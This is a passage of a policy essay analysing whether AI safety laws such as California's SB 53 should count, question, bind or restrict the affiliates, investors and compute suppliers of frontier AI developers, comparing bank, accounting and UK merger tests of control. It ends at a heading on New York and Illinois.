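# Should AI safety oversight cover a developer's affiliated companies?

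## AI developers, the companies around them, and what oversight does

A frontier AI developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, one of the general-purpose AI models that require the most computation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best-known examples. Few of them operate independently of other companies. A parent company may own the developer, a sister company may own the data centres on which it trains, and an investor may provide money and sometimes chips. Governments have begun to require safety documents and incident reports, and nearly all of these requirements apply to the developer itself. Writers on AI policy have hardly discussed whether officials should also examine the surrounding companies or make demands of them. An answer has to draw on evidence as varied as AI law, company filings and the experience of bank and insurance supervisors.

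A developer may be unable to keep its safety promises because of the companies around it. It might sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, but its parent could have the votes to release the model anyway. Or it might owe so much for data centres that it cannot afford the delay it promised. But most of what a cloud company or an investment fund does has no bearing on the safety of any model, and reviewers have limited time and expertise.

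In company law, one company controls another when it has the power to direct the other's decisions, through shares, board seats, a contract or some other influence, though the exact test varies between laws. An affiliate of a company is any person or company that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A developer and all its affiliates make up a group. But a company, such as a cloud supplier with a small shareholding, can matter a great deal to a developer even if neither controls the other. The wider term "related entity" covers any affiliate, investor, supplier or contractor whose conduct can affect the developer's safety.

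### What a developer does and what it needs

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so safety rules often address their security. Developers start with pretraining, a long run on a huge body of data, then adjust the weights further using narrower material and tasks that a program or a person can score. They then run the finished model for paying customers. All of this takes specialised chips in data centres. A compute supplier is a company that owns or runs them.

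Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering in the autumn of 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the six months to June, against revenue of $16.3 billion. In all of 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on these, while its revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, was $4.59 billion. Investors covered the difference, and Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding. It held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June.

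Anthropic has also committed to pay six partners more than $500 billion over a decade, according to Daily Sabah. Google is due about $114.5 billion of that, Amazon $110 billion or more, and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic disclosed that many portions of these agreements require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer with such agreements that paused a training run for safety reasons would therefore still owe much of the money. This ties safety to soundness, which is a company's ability to pay its debts and keep operating.

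Amazon and Google are both suppliers to Anthropic and among its largest shareholders. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion.

### What safety oversight consists of

Oversight of these companies relies mostly on documents they write themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024. All nine call for developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities, take measures against the worst outcomes, and write and publish a safety framework. The framework sets out which severe harms the developer looks for, such as help with biological weapons or large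 cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds a model capable of them. Any such promise to test, secure, delay or restrict a model is a safety commitment, whether the developer made it voluntarily or under a law.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while the deadline under California's 2025 law, SB 53, depends on the incident's severity. Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

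Outside evaluation is the least settled part of oversight. California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. An executive order of June 2026 kept such access voluntary.

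*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach of the same name. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to check. The report lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California still faces in putting the law into effect.

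Wills goes further in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, arguing for supervision like that of banks, in which officials can routinely demand non-public information and have discretion over how to respond to it. He wants the scope clearly defined and would start with the companies that build the most capable systems. He does not discuss developers' affiliates.

### Four structures in late 2026

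OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also advance a stated mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that at the time of the reorganisation the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. Although the Foundation holds a minority of the shares, it alone has special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and to replace any of them at any time.

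The committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI is also part of the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the Group's board. A review of only the company that trains the models would therefore leave out the committee with authority over how safely it trains them.

Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft reported a stake of about 25%, which it accounted for by the equity method, the usual treatment for a stake that brings influence without control. It also named OpenAI as a related party, which under accounting rules obliges it to disclose their dealings. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI over the year, and at the end of June OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion in unpaid bills. By then Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion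 of the $13.0 billion it had promised.

The figures have since changed. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in Microsoft's filing for the quarter to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) adds that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% and OpenAI's unpaid bills had grown to $7.2 billion. OpenAI can now buy from other cloud companies, but Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted for another $250 billion of its Azure cloud services, and under that month's agreement Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI is still private, though its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to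 The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Until it does, much of what outsiders can check about the money between the two companies comes from Microsoft.

Google DeepMind's formal structure is simpler. It is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, owns the data centres on which the laboratory trains. The developer, its compute supplier and its source of capital all belong to one group, so managers can decide how much computing power the laboratory gets, whereas OpenAI would have to sign a contract with another company. The group also does substantial business outside its own laboratory. Infobae reports that Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in a single quarter, and Anthropic's disclosures show that Google both supplies and partly owns Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's chief rivals.

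The newest of these combinations is xAI, which makes the Grok models and merged into the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Tunguz, an investor, reports from SpaceX's flotation filing that its satellite internet business, Starlink, brought in 61% of revenue and earned $4.4 billion in operating income in 2025. The AI segment, which also includes the social network X, brought in 17% of revenue and spent $6.4 billion on training Grok and building its Colossus data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, the group put $7.72 billion, or 76% of its capital spending, into AI infrastructure, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1*. xAI can spend far more than it earns as long as Starlink funds it, so a bad year for Starlink would be a problem for xAI.

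SpaceX, the parent of a developer that competes with Anthropic, also supplies some of the computing capacity that Anthropic's models run on. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* notes that this amount, $15 billion a year, nearly equals the combined 2025 revenue of SpaceX's space and satellite businesses.

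DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, is linked to its affiliated company through its founder, while the other developers have a parent company or a foundation. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by mathematical models. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet until 2026. The Information (2026) reports that the money came from Liang's personal wealth instead. The source would matter to a reviewer because money from the fund's balance sheet makes the laboratory depend directly on the fund's trading results.

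Liang has since increased his control of DeepSeek. Registry filings that Digitimes reported in April 2026 show his direct stake rising from 1% to 34%. Caproasia's *China $20 Billion AI Startup DeepSeek Co-Founder Liang Wenfeng Increased Share Capital* (2026) puts his total ownership at 84.3%, including his interest in a partnership that holds the remaining 66%. In June DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages instead of into DeepSeek itself. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains that they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The one exception is China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and can vote. Sacra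 repeats a Crunchbase report of another round in October, of $15.9 billion. If that is right, the holdings have probably changed again.

An investment arm is a fund or company in a group that holds stakes in other businesses or trades for profit. High-Flyer is a good example if it belongs to DeepSeek's group. Digitimes calls it affiliated with DeepSeek. Legally, that would depend on whether Liang controls both companies, and the fact that he founded High-Flyer does not prove that he controls it.

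### What "extending oversight" can mean

People who say that oversight should cover a developer's affiliates may mean any of four proposals, which differ a good deal in cost and in whom they would bind.

*Counting* affiliates means including them in the total that determines whether a law covers the developer. SB 53 does this. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a developer to stay under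 a threshold by splitting its business into several companies, but it places no burden on the affiliates themselves.

Asking for *information* about affiliates is different from imposing duties on them. A reviewer might want to know who can dismiss the developer's board, what happens under its cloud contract if it pays late, or which sister companies hold copies of the weights. The developer can often supply the answers, but when only the affiliate has them, the reviewer needs the power to question the affiliate directly. An obligation to answer is strictly speaking a duty, but it belongs with information because it doesn't change the affiliate's business.

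*Duties* on affiliates go further by regulating the affiliate's own conduct. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have written procedures for customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, according to the California Legislature's text. The requirement would have applied whether or not the operator had any ownership tie to the customer. By contrast, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, according to CSIS.

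Finally, oversight could *restrict dealings* between the developer and the companies around it. Loans, sales, guarantees, licences and transfers between companies in the same group are called intragroup transactions. A rule might forbid a parent company to withdraw cash that the developer needs for security, or forbid the developer to pass its model weights to a sister company with weaker protection. Barriers strong enough to shield one company from the demands or failure of the others are called ring-fencing. Banking law has many restrictions of this kind, but they are not among the measures that CSIS found recurring across frontier AI rules.

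An argument for one of these is rarely an argument for all of them. If a parent's finances could weaken a developer's safety work, officials have a reason to find out about those finances, but regulating the parent requires further justification. The four also don't have to be adopted in order. SB 1047, for example, would have imposed duties on compute suppliers without counting any of their revenue.

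### An invented group

Real corporate groups are complicated and change from quarter to quarter, so a made-up one is useful for testing rules. The companies and figures below are invented.

| Company | Parent's share | Business | Revenue last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | n/a | Holds shares in the other three | None |
| Labs | 80% | Trains models above 10^26 operations | $300 million |
| Compute | 55% | Runs data centres | $400 million from outside customers |
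| Ventures | 100% | Investment fund | $50 million |

A cloud company owns the other 20% of Labs. It has no board seat, and it supplies 70% of the computing power Labs uses.

Labs is a frontier developer because of the models it trains, but its own revenue of $300 million is below California's $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. Adding Ventures' revenue brings the total to only $350 million. Adding Compute's as well brings it to $750 million, which makes Labs a large frontier developer. Labs' status therefore depends on whether Compute, of which Parent owns only a little over half, counts as an affiliate.

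Labs could hardly train a model without the cloud company, but that company has only a fifth of the shares and no director on the board, so it may well fall outside the group and not be counted. A reviewer could ask Labs for the supply contract and learn on what grounds the cloud company may cut off service. A rule might also require the cloud company to report an unusually large training run, much as SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to watch for one.

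Ventures is probably the least relevant of the four in ordinary circumstances. But Parent could tell Labs to lend Ventures the money Labs had set aside to protect its model weights. Counting affiliates would not help, because the loan does not change any company's revenue. A right to information would reveal the loan, though perhaps only after the money was gone. A restriction on dealings within the group could prevent it.

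## When one company counts as affiliated with another

Labs, the hypothetical developer, exceeds California's revenue threshold only if its sister company Compute is an affiliate. SB 53 defines an affiliate in the usual way, as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or "through one or more intermediaries", so the definition covers chains of ownership. If Parent held its Labs shares through a holding company, it would still control both Labs and Compute.

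A company can keep control all the way down such a chain even as its ownership share shrinks. If it owns 55% of a second company, which owns 55% of a third, it has a claim on only about 30% of the third company's profits. But it can still outvote all the other shareholders in both companies.

SB 53's definitions section, which CounselStack reproduces, defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" but not "control". The omission hardly matters for Parent and Labs, since an 80% owner controls a company on any ordinary definition. But whether a 20% shareholder, or a founder with stakes in two companies, has control depends on the test that a court or the state's attorney general adopts. Banking, accounting and merger law each have a more developed test, and the three can produce different results for the same two companies.

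### Bank law: shares, directors and influence

The US Bank Holding Company Act determines which companies count as owners of banks and so come under the Federal Reserve. Its definition of "affiliate" is nearly the same as California's, but the Act also defines control. As the U.S. Code sets out, one company controls another in any of three situations:

- It owns, controls or can vote 25% or more of any class of the other's voting shares.
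- It controls the election of a majority of the other's directors.
- The Federal Reserve's Board determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it exercises "a controlling influence over the management or policies" of the other.

The Board starts by presuming that a company with less than 5% of the votes does not have a controlling influence. The words "any class" matter when a company has several kinds of share, because an investor might own a small part of the whole company and still hold a quarter of one class.

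It is hard to predict from the phrase alone who has a "controlling influence" over a company. In 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted presumptions of control, which it presented in *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* as a way of making its decisions more transparent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), an investor with 5% of a class of voting shares is presumed to control a company if business between them generates at least 10% of the company's annual revenues or expenses. That threshold falls to 5% for an investor with 10% of the votes and to 2% for one with 15%.

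A presumption of control can also arise when an investor holds a third or more of a company's total equity, even if the shares carry few votes, or when a 5% holder's employee serves as the company's chief executive. *Final rule codifies presumptions used by Fed to determine bank control* (regreport.info, 2020) quotes the Federal Reserve's reasoning that business ties and votes together make a controlling influence more likely. The Fed had previously also worried about a holder of more than 10% threatening to sell its stake unless the company did as it wished. It left such threats out of the 2020 presumptions, although the Board may still find control on other facts.

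An investor can contest the presumption by giving the Board evidence about all its relationships with the other company, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile, last checked in February 2026. If the Board still finds a controlling influence, it can order the investor to end the relationship or to apply for permission to keep it. A safety reviewer wouldn't need that power just to classify companies. The sliding scale is the useful part for AI, and a reviewer could apply it with little more than a share register and the year's invoices.

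### Accounting: power and returns

Accountants use a test of control to decide when a parent must combine another company's accounts with its own. Under IFRS 10, the international standard, an investor controls a company only if it has power over the company, is exposed to variable returns from it (such as dividends that rise and fall with the company's results), and can use its power to affect those returns (Better Regulation, *Appendix B Application guidance*, 2024). Microsoft and the other American companies report under US accounting rules, which differ in detail, so IFRS 10 serves here as a comparison.

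This test can give a very different result from bank law when companies jointly own a data centre. Suppose two companies each own half of a data-centre business and must agree on every important decision. Neither company controls the business under IFRS 10, as GlobalFinX's study guide *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* explains, but both control it under the Bank Holding Company Act because each has more than 25% of the votes.

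Parent's 55% stake in Compute would ordinarily satisfy both tests, so Compute would be an affiliate of Labs. But if the owners of the other 45% had to approve Compute's budget and main contracts, Compute might have no single controller under the accounting test. Labs would then fall back below California's threshold if California used that test.

The condition about returns also excludes people who have power but no money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The seven co-founders hold a single share through Founder LLC. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the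 directors.

Choosing most of the board counts as control under bank law, though the Act has its own rules on which trusts it covers. The trust probably does not have control under the accounting standard IFRS 10, which requires variable returns. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the trust has five "financially disinterested" trustees, and if its special share gives it no claim on profits, it has no variable returns. A reviewer who wants to know who could replace the people deciding on a dangerous release needs a test that includes the trust.

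Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The balance of power could change without anyone buying a share. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the founders' and employees' special shares for nothing. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

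### UK merger law: degrees of influence

UK law recognises levels of control well below a majority of the votes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, distinguishes full legal control, de facto control and material influence. A company has de facto control of another if it can determine the other's policy, and material influence if it can only affect that policy. "Policy" here means strategic direction and conduct in the market.

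The CMA applied these levels to Microsoft and OpenAI after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains its reasoning. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that much influence. OpenAI's later submission described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage, but the published decision omits the details as confidential.

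Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI. It could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly those that any large investor would want. But the CMA found that Microsoft had influence through its investment of more than $13 billion, its licence to OpenAI's technology, and its supply of compute. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for years, and the CMA concluded that this allowed it "to exert a high degree of influence".

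The events of November 2023 gave the CMA evidence both for and against the view that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and a board would normally give a controlling owner more notice. Microsoft then hired Altman temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. The CMA thought he might not have returned to OpenAI without this support. But most of the staff had also threatened to resign, and the CMA described Microsoft as an influential actor rather than the driver of events.

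In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and pursued business with third parties, and under terms announced that January it could obtain some of its compute elsewhere. The decision came before OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, so it does not settle how the CMA would classify Microsoft's present shareholding.

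Merger law covers changes in control. *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, an article by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved to a higher level of control over OpenAI. Microsoft had been at the same level since 2019, and too much time had passed for the CMA to review that earlier step. A safety law that borrowed the idea of material influence would not need this limit, because it could be based on who has influence over the developer on a given date.

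The CMA was assessing influence over commercial policy, which is a more serious difficulty for safety purposes. OpenAI told the CMA early in the case that OpenAI alone decides how to divide resources among research, safety work and products. The CMA's conclusion about commercial influence neither confirms nor refutes that claim.

### Dependence and common interest

A company controls a developer if it can decide what the developer does. A developer can depend heavily on a company that has no such control, so that losing it would do serious damage. For example, if one supplier runs most of the data centres that a developer uses, the developer may be unable to replace it for a year or more, even if the supplier has never owned a share in the developer or attended a board meeting.

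Dependence can turn into influence when the supplier is able and willing to exploit it. The CMA looks for this in AI cases by examining whether a compute agreement, or a developer's need for one investor's money, creates a dependency that lets the other side influence or control the developer's commercial policy. The Federal Reserve also considers business ties in its presumptions of control, but only for an investor that already has at least 5% of a class of voting shares. Under IFRS 10, even a supplier that is hard to replace doesn't have control unless it has power over the developer.

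A developer can depend on something without giving anyone influence over its decisions. If its only data centre burns down or its supplier goes bankrupt, the developer has a serious problem, but nobody has told it what to do. A reviewer would want to know about such risks, but it would be wrong to record them by calling the supplier a controller.

Two companies can also share an investor without being affiliates. Google, for example, controls Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic, but the two laboratories are affiliates only if Google also controls Anthropic. IBTimes Australia reports that strategic partners hold most of a class of Anthropic stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them. If Google's shares are of this class, they would generally not count towards the 25% of voting shares that establishes control under bank law, but they would count towards the one-third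 of total equity at which control is presumed.

When the common owner is an individual, as Liang Wenfeng may be for DeepSeek and High-Flyer, whether the companies are affiliates can depend on the statute's wording. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, only a "company" can have control. That term covers corporations, partnerships, associations and many trusts, but not individuals, so Liang's personal control of both businesses would not make them affiliates. California's SB 53 refers to a "person", which in legal usage normally includes individuals, so the two are very probably affiliates under that law if Liang controls both.

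### The tests applied

The Bank Holding Company Act does not apply to AI developers, and nobody has applied any of the tests to most of these relationships. Except for the CMA's finding on Microsoft, the entries are inferences from reported facts. In the last column, "control" has its ordinary meaning.

| Relationship | US bank law | IFRS 10 | UK merger law | California, ordinary sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
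| SpaceX and xAI, which it owns outright | Control | Control | Control | Affiliate |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group (26%, appoints every director) | Control | Probably control | Probably control | Affiliate |
| Microsoft and OpenAI Group (24%, major supplier) | Presumed control if its shares count as voting shares | No control | Material influence, as the CMA found in 2025 | Probably not |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic (elects most directors) | Control, if the Act covers the trust | Probably no control | At least material influence | Probably an affiliate |
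| High-Flyer and DeepSeek (same founder) | Not affiliates through Liang alone | No control through Liang alone | Common control possible | Affiliates if Liang controls both |
| Parent and Compute (55%) | Control | Control, unless other owners must agree | Control | Affiliate |
| Cloud company and Labs (20%, supplies 70% of compute) | Presumed control | No control | Probably material influence | Probably not |

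Small changes in Microsoft's shareholding have changed its position under bank law. If the roughly 27% it held at the reorganisation were voting shares, it was above the 25% line and would have had control without any inquiry into its influence. At 24% it is below the line, but two presumptions of control would still apply. One covers an investor that had such control within the past two years and still has at least 15% of the votes. The other comes from the sliding scale, under which business worth 2% of OpenAI's expenses is enough for a holder of this size. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which would be less than 2% only if OpenAI's annual expenses exceeded $1.2 trillion.

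This depends on treating Microsoft's shares as voting shares, which is questionable because the Foundation alone appoints the directors. If they are not voting shares, the nearest presumption requires a third of total equity, and 24% is well below that.

The cloud company with 20% of Labs is a simpler example of the disagreement. Its stake is below 25% and it has no director on the board. But the Federal Reserve's rule would presume control, because the company has more than 15% of the votes and supplies 70% of Labs's computing power, which must account for far more than 2% of Labs's expenses. The cloud company could reply, with good reason, that Parent, with 80%, can outvote it on everything. Under the accounting test, the cloud company wouldn't control Labs in the first place, because Parent has the power over Labs. The CMA would ask how quickly Labs could find another supplier. If that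 would take a year, the cloud company probably has material influence.

The accounting test seems the best fit for counting revenue, because companies already prepare consolidated accounts and auditors check them. The material influence test is better for deciding whom to question, since it can cover a supplier like the cloud company. It is also slow to apply. The CMA took fifteen months to classify one relationship, which kept changing during the review.

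### A supplier owned by a rival

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI, became public in May 2026. That month, Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would keep using a separate site, Colossus 2. But by June, Anthropic had booked capacity there too, and Google had bought capacity from xAI, according to an update by the software developer Willison.

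The contract has grown well beyond its original $1.25 billion a month. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports, citing Anthropic's amended filing, that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The agreements run through 2029 with a spending ceiling of $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027.

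Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, he said SpaceX wanted to be able to reclaim capacity if its own demand grew. That demand includes training Grok.

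None of this makes SpaceX an affiliate of Anthropic in the ordinary sense. The reported link is a contract, and neither company is known to own shares in the other. Bank law initially presumes that a company with no votes in another does not control it. Under IFRS 10, a supplier's right to end a contract would not normally give it power over the customer. Of the three, only UK law leaves much room for argument, because the CMA accepts that a compute agreement can by itself give material influence, especially if it is exclusive. Anthropic's agreement is not exclusive, since Google and Amazon also supply it. The agreement's $120.5 billion ceiling equals about 13% of the $900.9 billion in total commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November.

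SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If doing a large amount of business together were enough to establish control, each company might control the other, which makes no sense. The Federal Reserve avoids this result by requiring that the controlling company hold at least some votes in the other.

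SpaceX is best described as a related entity of Anthropic and an affiliate of xAI. A review limited to Anthropic's affiliates would miss SpaceX, a supplier that can take back computing power for a competing laboratory. A review of xAI's group would immediately find SpaceX and its contract with Anthropic, listed as income from a customer. The contract belongs in both reviews, but a list of affiliates would bring it only into xAI's.

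### Whether a major investor is an affiliate

The law firm Steptoe summarised SB 53 in 2025 as counting the revenue of a developer "and its affiliates, potentially including major investors". It did not explain why investors might be included. If its reading is right, the revenue of minority shareholders such as Microsoft could count towards a developer's total.

The text of SB 53 gives this reading limited support. The definition of "affiliate" does not mention investors or the size of an investment. A major investor is an affiliate if it controls the developer, as Parent controls Labs. But a very large investment may come without control, an arrangement most of DeepSeek's outside investors accepted.

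On the more natural reading of SB 53, a holding of 20% or 24% does not by itself make an investor an affiliate. A lawyer could still argue for a wider meaning. The definition covers indirect control and sets no minimum percentage, so a court might decide that strong influence is enough. Other statutes count against this argument, because Congress wrote "controlling influence" into the Bank Holding Company Act alongside its share threshold, and UK law treats material influence as a separate level, while California's legislature wrote only "control". SB 53 also carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a reason to avoid a meaning that developers could not have foreseen.

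The disagreement has little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose own revenues are far above $500 million. It could determine whether a younger developer counts as a large frontier developer if it has modest sales and a very large company as a minority shareholder. If the cloud company counted as an affiliate of Labs, its revenue would almost certainly make Labs a large frontier developer, even if Compute did not count.

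## What present AI laws ask of affiliates

Laws on frontier AI mention affiliates mainly to measure how big a developer is. California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's but places its safety duties on the developer alone. New York and Illinois also make large developers disclose who owns them. A bill now before the US Congress would bind affiliates directly, but only in an emergency.

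### California: affiliates' revenue, developers' duties

Labs, the invented developer, has more duties under SB 53 if it crosses the law's $500 million threshold. Below the threshold, according to the California Legislature's committee analysis, its three main duties are to publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Above it, Labs must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. Its confidential summaries on internal use are normally due every three months, and it must give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

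An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. Labs, with $300 million of its own revenue, would have been covered whether or not Compute's revenue counted. Raising the threshold spared small developers some work, but it also made coverage depend on affiliates' revenue for any developer earning between $100 million and $500 million.

If Parent sold enough of Compute to lose control, Labs' total would fall from $750 million to $350 million, and Labs would escape the heavier duties with the same staff and models. The timing of the sale could also be disputed, because SB 53 counts revenue from the preceding calendar year but sets no date on which a company must be an affiliate. If Parent sold in January, Labs could argue that Compute was no longer an affiliate and that its earlier revenue no longer counted. The state could reply that Compute was an affiliate when it earned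 the money.

It is also unclear whether sales between companies in the group count toward the total. Suppose Compute charges Labs $100 million, which the invented figures leave out. Adding up each company's own revenue gives $850 million, while consolidated accounts, which remove sales within the group, give $750 million. Labs is over the threshold either way. But if Compute had only $120 million of outside revenue, the group would total $570 million by simple addition and $470 million on consolidated accounts, so Labs would be over the threshold only by simple addition. The statute refers to gross revenues that the companies "collectively" had. "Gross" suggests that nothing is deducted, while "collectively" suggests treating the group as one business, which cannot earn revenue from itself. The second reading seems better, because under the first a group could become a large developer merely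 by having its own companies bill each other more.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

SB 53's duties fall on the "person" who trained the model, however the revenue question is resolved. If Labs ignored its own safety framework on Parent's orders, Labs would have broken the law and would face the penalty, but SB 53 places no separate duty on Parent. The ban on false statements also applies to developers, so it probably would not cover a misleading claim that Parent made in its own name about Labs' models, although securities law might.

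The whistleblower protections have the same limit: they cover only employees of the developer who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer at Compute who found that someone had copied Labs' weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, so it is less useful for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

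### When a sister company uses or retrains the model

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Under the definitions that CounselStack reproduces, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a "third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Making it available mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so Labs can put a model on Compute's servers for training without deploying it. It is unclear whether Labs would deploy a finished model by giving it to Ventures to trade shares, because the definitions do not specify whether a sister company is a third party.

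Ventures is arguably a third party. It is a separate legal person from Labs, and the legislature, which had defined "affiliate" a few lines earlier, could easily have excluded affiliates from "third party". On the other hand, business people often use "third party" to mean someone outside the group. SB 53 also treats internal use separately from deployment, and a group that keeps a model to itself looks more like an internal user than a seller.

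If Ventures is a third party, Labs must publish a report. If it is not, the handover is at most internal use, and only large developers must send the state summaries of that. If its group earned $350 million, Labs would not count as large and would have nothing to report. Even a large developer might argue that it had nothing to summarise, because the duty covers the developer's own use of its models, and the user here is Ventures. A sensible regulator would not want a powerful model to go unreported in this way. The simplest fix would be to state that an affiliate's use counts either as deployment or as the developer's own use.

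The training threshold has a similar gap. The count towards 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies". Suppose Labs trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and a new sister company, Tuning, improves it with another 0.2 × 10^26. The final model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company performed 10^26 by itself.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a strict reading, neither Labs nor Tuning used enough, so there could be a frontier model without a frontier developer. The state could answer with two arguments. If Labs planned the whole project and Tuning merely carried out its instructions, Labs arguably applied the fine-tuning itself. And because the count for a fine-tuned model includes the original training run, Labs' 0.9 × 10^26 operations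 arguably count toward Tuning's total. Both arguments are plausible, but the first would make Labs the developer and the second would make it Tuning.

SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no matching rule for their computing power. This is odd, because computing power is what brings a developer under the law. A short amendment counting all training by a developer "together with its affiliates" would address the case of Labs and Tuning.

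### New York and Illinois: disclosing owners

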